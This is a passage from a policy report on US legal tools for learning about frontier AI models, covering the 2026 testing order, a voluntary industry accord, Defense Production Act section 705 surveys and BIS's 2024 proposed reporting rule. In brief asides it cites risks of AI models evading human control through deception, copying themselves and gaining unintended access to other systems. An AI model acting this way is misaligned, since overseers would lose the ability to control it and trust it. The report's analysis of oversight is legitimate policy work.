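Executive Order 14409, which prompted the halt, created a second testing route with security agencies in charge. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days' access to advanced models before release, but the White House dropped that draft about two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

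Section 3 of the order, in the text that the White House sent to the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a process with five steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to take part approaches the government while its model is still in development, to find out whether the model is covered.
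3. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department.
4. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

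The 30 days are counted back from release to the partners, which may come well before release to the public. The period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered the government two days would still meet the order's terms. A company that used a powerful model only internally would have no release date to count back from, although it could still ask the NSA for a decision.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below it, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to test it. Because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot work out whether its model meets it the way it could with a limit on training compute. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model qualified, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria.

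NIST has a small role. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA director consults about covered models. The order does not mention CAISI. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as its authority for making a company wait for approval. The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. That same month the administration used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Section 3(c) does not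 mention reporting, and a duty to file information is not a licence or a permit, so the clause would not prevent one. But nothing else in section 3 creates such a duty.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting and that the framework was likely to resemble the evaluations already under way.

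Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the framework's details. The framework was likely to include rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property during the government's 30 days of access. Outsiders did not know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

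The order allows this secrecy because it does not require publication. There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to stay just under a published threshold. But that reason does not apply to the rules on who may join, what happens to a company's data or how the government picks its partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria evaluators apply or who the trusted partners are. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who feared that the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small developer that missed the August briefing would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the terms.

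In early August a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to advanced models. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published, they argued that opaque, case-by-case restrictions make Chinese models look more predictable to customers. Besides the order to Anthropic, they cited OpenAI's limits on public access to GPT-5.6, which followed discussions with the administration, according to MeriTalk. The OpenAI case is harder to reconcile with a voluntary scheme. Ropes & Gray had cautioned in June that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure, and that the order's voluntary arrangements could become requirements in practice.

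### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed another set of promises at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

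The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. They also promised protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

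President Trump described it as "morally binding", which gives courts nothing to enforce, and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to "police yourselves". Amodei said at the White House that they were still discussing how to address the technology's "very real risks".

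For a government that needs information, the accord's main weakness is that the audit reports go to the company's own board. None of the promises reported at the time gave officials a right to a copy. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to write the steps into law later. If Congress did so and required companies to file the audits with an agency, the auditors could become a useful source for a treaty declaration, much as financial auditors check the accounts that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

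### Who can decline, and who checks the NSA

The Congressional Research Service says the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The GLM-5.2 assessment offers some evidence that a short review can be enough. CAISI completed a broad set of tests in 22 days, though it had the weights and did not have to wait for a developer to arrange access.

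The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the order lets the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert who could catch a mistake. The order is loosely drafted on this point, since three agencies develop the tests together and the sentence that gives the director "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, individual models or both. But the federation's reading is a natural one. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer that disagreed with a decision might also be unable to examine the test behind it.

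The federation proposes using research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and units of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as third-party assessors. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The federation acknowledges that the plan would add time. The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because they already work with the agencies that run the benchmark and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. They could catch technical errors, but other countries might not accept them as neutral.

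The agencies may also be unable to do the work. The administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Congressional Research Service says that the order relies on existing budgets. It also says that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

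### What a declaration could use

Voluntary testing has several advantages. CAISI could sign an agreement with xAI without waiting for Congress or writing a regulation, and its staff drafted the 2026 agreements to be adaptable as AI changes. Because NIST cannot punish them, developers are probably more willing to hand over models with the safeguards removed. Government scientists also get regular practice on the newest systems, with help from the engineers who built them. Under a compulsory scheme that began with hostile companies and inexperienced inspectors, the government could easily learn less in the first year than CAISI does now.

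Much of this would be useful to whoever compiled an American declaration. The government would already have people who can test a model's abilities and recognise when a developer's description of them is wrong. It would also have working contacts at five large companies and classified facilities for the most sensitive tests. If a treaty required states to report dangerous capabilities, CAISI could use its methods to measure them in any model that a developer chose to submit.

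The legal side is much weaker. The table puts the seven questions from the start of the report to both testing schemes.

| Question | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | At most, the five companies that signed | No developer |
| What can the government ask for? | Access to major new models | Access to models above a classified cyber threshold |
| How often? | Before and after release; no public timetable | For up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
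| May officials enter premises? | No public term allows it | The order gives no right of entry |
| What is the penalty? | None in NIST's statutes | None |
| May the information go abroad? | No public term settles it | Depends on confidentiality terms in the unpublished framework |
| When does the power expire? | When the agreement ends; notice terms not public | When any President revokes the order |

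Tests of a finished model do not produce the compute estimates, training data and chip registers that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for. CAISI can measure how well a model attacks a web browser without learning whether its developer used 10^25 or 10^26 operations to train it, and access to the model through a cloud service does not show what else the company is running in its data centres. A developer might volunteer the figures, but an official who signed a declaration based on them could not vouch that they were complete.

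Governments can sometimes share test results abroad, as the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows. But Kimi K3 was an open-weight model, so neither government needed the developer's permission to discuss it. Sharing results for a closed American model would depend on the confidentiality terms, which companies agreed to with the US government in mind, not a treaty body that might include China.

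The two schemes also start too late for the draft treaty, which would require a report before training begins. Both are built around release, when the developer has already finished most or all of the training. To meet the treaty's deadline, an agency would need to know about models that do not yet exist and that companies may have no plans to release.

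## The Defense Production Act power to demand information

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President compel companies to give the government information, a power NIST does not have over AI developers.

The Act originally had seven parts, called titles. Four lapsed after the Korean War, ending powers to requisition property and cap prices and wages, according to congressional testimony by a Congressional Research Service analyst (Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*). Titles I, III and VII remain. Title I lets the President make companies accept particular contracts and perform them ahead of other work. In April 2020 the health department used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. Title III lets the government pay for more production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the definitions,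 the expiry date and several separate powers, including the one in section 705.

### What section 705 allows

The President may obtain information under section 705 "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can require a whole class of companies to report regularly, such as every quarter. A subpoena orders one person or company to testify or hand over documents, and a federal court can enforce it. The words "or otherwise" allow less formal methods, such as a questionnaire with a covering letter.

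The section lets the government require companies to keep records as well as give written answers. Without such a requirement, an AI developer might keep no log of the computing power it used on abandoned training runs. Officials may also inspect books, premises and property, so in principle they could visit a data centre and count the chips, although they would usually need a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. They may also take testimony under oath. These powers apply to "any person", which includes corporations and is not limited to defence contractors, so BIS could question the cloud company that rents out the chips as well as the developer that uses them.

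The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate" to "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. The section leaves that judgement to the President's discretion, and a court would probably not examine it closely. An agency must still connect its questions to something the Act provides for. It could clearly ask whether a supplier obeyed a priority order, but it might not be able to gather facts only because a treaty calls for them.

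Under another sentence, the power includes obtaining information for industry studies, which assess how well American industry can support the national defence. This makes the connection much easier to show, because BIS can survey an industry without planning to order or subsidise anything. BIS relies mainly on this sentence for its surveys.

The section also sets two conditions on using the power. A competent official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition could complicate AI reporting, because a developer that had already given CAISI its compute figures voluntarily could tell BIS to get them from CAISI. BIS would then have to argue that voluntarily shared figures are not authoritative enough.

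A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is probably higher, because a general sentencing law overrides many older limits and would allow up to $200,000 for a company convicted of an offence of this grade. Either sum is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model. A subpoena puts more pressure on a rich company, because if the company defies a court order to comply, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow each day until it complies. Executives also have reason to take the threat of prison seriously.

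### How far "national defense" stretches

BIS's industry studies must concern the national defence, so the definition of that term determines what BIS can study. The definition covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space, aid to other countries' militaries and critical infrastructure, and any directly related activity. It also includes preparing for disasters and protecting and restoring critical infrastructure at home.

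Congress widened the Act's definition of national defense to include emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Presidents have used the Act for these broader purposes. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months, some of them to restore electricity. In 2022, the Biden administration used Title I to ease a shortage of infant formula.

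The definition would easily cover a study of AI models that the armed forces use or that could help attackers shut down a power grid. A study of whether a company's internal model tends to deceive its developers would be harder to fit under the definition, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers AI safety reporting at all.

### From the President to BIS

Section 705 gives the power to the President, who has delegated it, mainly through Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012. Levin says these delegations give the Secretary of Commerce the authority to collect information for industrial assessments. The order requires the Secretary to analyse how well particular industries could support the national defence, and the Secretary has delegated that work to BIS.

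Departments other than Commerce can also use section 705. The order lets the head of each agency use most Title VII powers to carry out the duties it assigns to that agency, so the Energy Department, for example, could demand information related to its role in energy supply. But BIS has the most experience using this power, and has published rules for its surveys in Part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

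President Trump amended the 2012 order in March 2026 and again in September. The September amendment lets the Interior and Energy departments act independently on energy and lets the secretaries of the Interior, Commerce and Energy each use section 101, the power over contracts and materials, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). None of those changes concerns section 705. BIS was also starting a new industry survey in November, which suggests that neither amendment removed its authority. But a President could reassign the power to collect AI reports to another department by executive order.

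### How an industry survey runs

BIS typically studies an industry at the request of another part of the government that depends on it, often one of the armed services. BIS drafts a questionnaire and gets it cleared by the White House budget office, which reviews federal requests for information from ten or more people or companies. BIS then chooses the recipients and sends each one the questionnaire with a letter that sets the deadline.

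Part 702 requires every recipient to return a complete response by that date. A company that gives only totals where BIS asked for details has not complied. BIS may grant more time, but the original deadline stands while it considers the request. BIS may also excuse a company that has no presence in the United States, has nothing to do with the subject of the survey, or has been in business for less than a year. The exemption for new companies could matter in AI, where companies sometimes raise enough money to train large models within months of being founded.

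A company cannot withhold an answer because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier, but a separate section of the Act protects it from liability for what it does to comply with an order under the Act. Someone at the company must certify that the answers are correct. Deliberately giving BIS a false answer is a felony under a general federal statute, punishable by up to five years in prison, a much heavier penalty than the one for refusing to answer.

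The newest example is a survey on additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. On 16 November 2026 Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would ask about 500 manufacturing entities what keeps printed parts out of defence production, including the cost and time needed to get a part approved. If the survey follows BIS's usual practice, each recipient's letter will set a deadline, and a company that ignores it will first hear from BIS staff, then may receive a subpoena, and will face prosecution only as a last resort.

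Prosecutions seem to be very rare, and there is no well-known case of a court punishing a company for ignoring a BIS survey. Most companies probably answer because the letter says the law requires it and because many sell to the government or need export licences from BIS. An AI developer with a strong reason to hide a training run would be much harder to compel with these penalties than a maker of machine parts.

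Such surveys are also limited as a basis for a treaty declaration because they bind only the companies that receive them, and BIS cannot send one to a developer it has never heard of. A survey also describes an industry at only one moment. To learn of every large training run before it starts, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require, BIS would need a regulation that required developers to report without being asked.

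### Who may see the answers

Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing information if the President considers it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. They may disclose it only if the President determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

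BIS's rules go further and treat every survey response as confidential, whether or not the company asks. Under those rules, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS decides whether to disclose a response. BIS normally combines the answers in its public reports so that readers cannot identify individual companies.

The government could therefore send a developer's figures to a treaty body only if an official found that keeping them secret would harm the national defence. The Under Secretary could conceivably find this if China had agreed to declare its training runs only on condition that the United States did the same, since withholding American data would then deprive the United States of information about Chinese AI. But the exception seems designed for unusual cases, and a company would probably sue if BIS relied on it every quarter.

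The government might try to avoid the problem by declaring only national totals. That works for an industry with hundreds of firms, but so few companies train frontier models that another government could often work out each one's share, especially if it already knew the size of the largest data centres. A total would also not satisfy a treaty that required a report on each training run.

### Whether the power exists today

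Section 705 was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Most of the Act has always needed periodic renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four sections that do not expire, and section 705 is not among them. The four include the sections on voluntary agreements with industry and on reviewing foreign investment.

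Congress has renewed the expiring parts of the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950. Two of the more recent renewals lasted five and six years, but the latest have been much shorter. Those parts lapsed on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived them until 30 January 2026. In December the annual defence bill extended them to 30 September 2026.

Congress then postponed the expiry by ten more weeks, from 30 September to 11 December 2026, in Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, and the President signed it on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). On 22 October President Trump invoked the Act to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026).

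The Act has therefore had four expiry dates in fifteen months. Nothing in the votes suggests that Congress wants to abolish it. The extensions passed as small parts of much larger bills, so the Act's survival has depended on whether Congress could agree on the rest of those bills. The 2025 lapse lasted about six weeks, long enough for a quarterly filing to fall due while the government had no clear power to demand it. After an earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, Congress renewed the Act retroactively. Retroactive renewal can protect what officials did during the lapse, but it would be unfair, and perhaps unconstitutional, to punish a company for ignoring a demand that had no legal force when it arrived.

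Section 705 gives the President the power to demand information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but the expiry clause appears to end section 705 along with most of Title VII. The government could argue that Congress wanted officials to be able to finish inquiries after the rest of the Act had expired. A company that received a new survey in that period could reply that there was no longer an Act to administer. The two extra years might allow an investigation already under way to continue, but they would be a weak basis for requiring new reports to a treaty body.

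### What H.R. 7688 would change

Congress is considering a longer renewal. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, in February with two Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A June draft on the House Rules Committee (2026) website repeats the bill's wording and appears to be an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would give the renewal another way to become law.

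The table sets the seven questions against section 705 as it stood in early December 2026 and shows what the bill would change.

| Question | Section 705 now | Change under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Any person or company; a survey binds those who receive it | None |
| What can the government ask for? | Reports, records and testimony connected with the Act or an industry study | No sensitive personal information |
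| How often? | As often as a regulation or survey requires | None |
| May officials enter premises? | Yes, to inspect premises, property and records | None |
| What is the penalty? | A fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Maximum fine rises to $100,000 |
| May the information go abroad? | Only if withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence | Maximum fine for improper disclosure rises to $100,000 |
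| When does the power expire? | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

The later expiry date would help most. Five years is still short for a treaty that might last decades, but it would give BIS time to write a regulation and collect several rounds of reports. The larger fine would still be too small to deter a frontier developer.

The limit on personal information could make it hard to collect training data. The bill defines sensitive information as anything whose loss or disclosure could cause a person substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments collect all the data used in a reportable training run, and data gathered from the web or from users' conversations almost certainly includes such information. Figures on compute and chips would not raise this problem.

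The bill would also add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which might strengthen the case for asking developers whether their models could help someone make a pathogen. A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study AI among other fields and advise the government, but it would have no power over companies.

### Orders to produce and orders to report

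The best-known threat to use the Act against an AI company concerned Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a public statement on 26 February 2026 that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Act to force the company to remove those restrictions. The threat did not involve section 705. The department did not carry it out, so no court had to decide whether the Act allows the government to force such a change.

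Such an order would have relied on Title I, under which a company must supply what the government chooses to buy. But BIS's rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a model without the restrictions and that they were among its usual terms. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model and that the restrictions were not part of the product. The Congressional Research Service reads H.R. 7688 as limiting Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, which could make such orders harder to issue in future.

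A demand under section 705 is much less intrusive. The company has to disclose facts, but it keeps control of its product and can keep selling it on the same terms. The government also has less to prove. It needs a proper purpose for its questions but does not have to show that the company can fulfil a contract. Section 705 would not let officials stop a training run or delay a release, whatever they learned from the answers. A treaty that banned some kinds of training would therefore need another law to enforce it, while one that only required declarations would need the kind of power BIS used in January 2024, when it sent AI developers a compulsory survey.

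## The 2023 reporting order and the 2024 proposed rule

BIS sent the survey to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave federal agencies work to do themselves, such as writing guidelines, but section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring private companies to report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. BIS sent the survey just before that deadline. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation that would have required reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order before BIS had finalized the regulation.

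This is the closest the United States has come to a compulsory AI declaration. Anyone drafting one now would probably start from BIS's definitions, thresholds and deadlines.

### What section 4.2 required

Companies had to report on models if they were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as general-purpose models that learn from broad data, usually without human labels, and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards that make it refuse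 such requests still meets the definition.

Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The order required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until NIST did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. They did not have to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no result to report.

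Separately, any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This requirement applied to cloud companies that rent out chips and train no models themselves.

The order required the Secretary to set technical thresholds for reporting and supplied interim ones. A model was reportable if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, probably because specialised biological models can be dangerous despite being much smaller than chatbots. A computing cluster was reportable if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

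Section 4.2 also required the Secretary to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. These rules relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. They could not have required reports on the models that OpenAI or Google trained for themselves.

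### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said at Stanford University the same day that the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report models trained with a great deal of computing power. The companies would also have to share information about their safety tests.

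Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had used the Act to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", but it did not mention a survey. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) connected the survey to the announcement in September, after the proposed rule had given the survey's date.

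BIS did not name the recipients. The proposed rule describes them only as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the few American companies working on models near that scale, so they are the most likely recipients.

The Software & Information Industry Association, an industry group, suggested changes to the BIS questionnaire (SIIA, 2024). Its suggestions imply that BIS had asked for scores on a set of general benchmarks and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and had asked whether companies would pause development or deployment and what role external evaluators played. SIIA thought BIS should ask whether a company had put the right safeguards in place and focus less on pauses. It added that external evaluators are usually in no position to decide whether a model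 is fit to deploy. It also wanted room for longer, explanatory answers, so the form probably relied on fixed choices or short replies.

The answers to what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called a "pilot survey" are confidential under section 705. The proposed rule contains one hint about them, a remark that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". BIS cited an outside count of large models for this, but it probably would not have made the remark if the survey had found many finished models above the threshold.

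### The proposed rule

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024 and gave the public 30 days to comment. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the regulations for industry surveys (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to contact BIS themselves, without waiting for it to find them and send a questionnaire.

The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. Universities and nonprofit laboratories counted as companies. The law firm Steptoe noted that the text did not mention subsidiaries, which suggested that they were not covered. Subsidiaries formed in the United States would have been covered as American organisations, so the gap mainly concerned foreign ones. An American developer might have moved a training run to a foreign subsidiary and argued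 that it had nothing to report.

The proposed rule also seems to have missed foreign companies that operated data centres in the United States without forming an American company. Steptoe read the rule as covering any entity in the country, but the text applies the words "located in the United States" only to individuals. This would be a serious gap in a treaty declaration, which has to cover everyone on a state's territory.

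#### What triggered a report

The proposed rule required a covered person to notify BIS of any "applicable activity", which meant conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring or developing a cluster above 10^20 operations a second. These thresholds came from the order, but BIS changed several details.

The proposed rule would have covered large training runs for any AI model, so a company would not have had to decide whether its model was a dual-use foundation model before notifying BIS. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey. For computing clusters, it raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some slower systems. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so the rule could have covered several buildings linked by a fast enough network.

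BIS added two counting rules. The first counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third, the basic step in training, as two operations. The second required a cluster's speed to be stated "without sparsity", because chipmakers often advertise a higher speed for calculations that skip zeros.

The rule counted later stages such as fine-tuning as training, but it did not explain when several stages added up to one "training run". A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to refine it, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26, could have claimed that these were separate runs and that neither was reportable. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by counting later rounds of training towards the total.

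#### Notifications, questions and closing reports

Notifications were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and had to include applicable activities planned for the next six months. A notification could be short, because BIS would reply with detailed questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The company had 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete and seven days to answer any request for clarification, unless BIS gave it more time.

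The questions had to cover the executive order's three subjects: training plans, ownership and protection of the weights, and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, "other information" about safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The rule's introduction lists all four as requirements of section 4.2 of the order, but section 4.2 does not include the fourth. This addition would have let BIS ask about almost any danger a developer had noticed, but it was also the part most open to a challenge that BIS had exceeded its instructions.

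The four subjects did not include computing clusters. MIRI (2024), the institute that later published the draft treaty, recommended adding a fifth subject covering the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. BIS could have asked about clusters anyway, because its list was not exhaustive, but a company would have found it harder to object if the text had listed them.

Under the proposed rule, a company that had filed a notification and then had no applicable activity would have had to affirm this to BIS each quarter. After seven consecutive quarters of affirmations, or 21 months, it could have stopped until it had new activity to report. The affirmations would have helped BIS distinguish a developer that had given up large training runs from one that had failed to file.

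BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report.

The table puts the seven questions to the survey and the proposed rule.

| Question | January 2024 survey | Proposed rule |
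|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The companies that received it | Any covered US person with a run above 10^26 operations or a new cluster above 10^20 operations a second |
| What can the government ask for? | Apparently benchmark scores, safety tests and safety practices | Training plans, protection of weights, red-team results and other safety or security information |
| How often? | Once | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
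| May officials enter premises? | Only under section 705 itself | Only under section 705 itself |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | The same |
| May the information go abroad? | Only if withholding it would harm the national defence | The same |
| When does the power expire? | With section 705 | With section 705, or earlier if BIS repealed the rule |

Of the federal instruments for learning about AI, the proposed rule came closest to what the draft treaty would require, because reports would have been regular and could have arrived before training began. But the rule was still far narrower. The treaty's reporting threshold for training runs is 10,000 times lower, and its threshold for chips, 16 H100s, is about 6,000 times lower. The rule also would not have required companies to provide training code or data.

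### BIS's reasons

Section 705 covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defence, so BIS had to show how AI training runs affected defence. It said that manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and accurate, and to help satellites and radar separate signals from noise. Dual-use foundation models could improve such products further, and other countries were working to use them in their militaries. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build these models and whether it should act to increase the supply.

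BIS gave separate reasons for asking about safety and security. An unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military equipment. An enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depended on. Adversaries or terrorists might also use a model to develop weapons, in which case the defence industry would need to prepare countermeasures. An industry study is meant to assess whether American industry can supply a product. The last reason is further from that purpose because it concerns what criminals and foreign governments might do with the product.

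In January, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, had described the purpose more simply. He said in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe "before they're released to the public". That aim is reasonable, but it concerns consumer and public safety, and the Defense Production Act is not a general safety law.

### A worked example

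A calculation shows how the thresholds and dates would have worked together. Take a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that training runs at 40 per cent of the maximum:

10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them, which would cost roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices. The newer B200 is a little more than twice as fast, so about 44,000 would be enough.

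Both chips run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which some developers now use for much of their training. At that speed, 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s would reach the threshold. The proposed rule did not specify a number format, so the owner of 30,000 B200s could have argued that its cluster was below the threshold while BIS argued that it was above.

Suppose the rule had taken effect and the company planned to start training on 1 September 2026. The run would pass 10^26 operations late on 29 September.

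| Notification due | Covers plans up to | Must it mention the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 | No |
| 15 April 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Yes, for the first time |
| 15 July 2026 | 15 January 2027 | Yes |
| 15 October 2026 | 15 April 2027 | Yes, as an activity of the past quarter |

BIS would learn of the run on 15 April, four and a half months before it began. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due by 31 May, leaving officials three months to study them. The cluster would also be reportable if its speed exceeded 10^20 operations a second. If the developer rented the cluster, the cloud company would report the cluster and the developer would report the run, and BIS could compare the two reports.

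The timetable works much less well when a company decides suddenly to train a model. A company that decided on 16 July to start training that day could leave the run out of its 15 July notification. The run would pass the threshold around 14 August, but the next notification would not be due until 15 October. BIS might not have detailed answers until mid-November. MIRI warned that companies could time risky runs to begin just after a report, and proposed that they notify BIS of any unplanned run promptly, for example within one business week.

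Larger clusters widen this gap. A cluster ten times as fast would reach 10^26 operations in less than three days, so a developer could complete about thirty such runs between quarterly reports.

No official count shows how many models and clusters exceed these thresholds in 2026, because the reporting that would have provided one never began, but there are certainly more than in 2024. By outside estimates, xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. By then its data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips, roughly twice the number needed to reach the cluster threshold. Most of the leading American developers' top models in 2026 probably exceed the model threshold too, and there may be dozens of models and dozens of clusters above the thresholds. The number of companies above them has probably grown much less, because few can afford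 the chips.

### Compute, burden and security in the public comments

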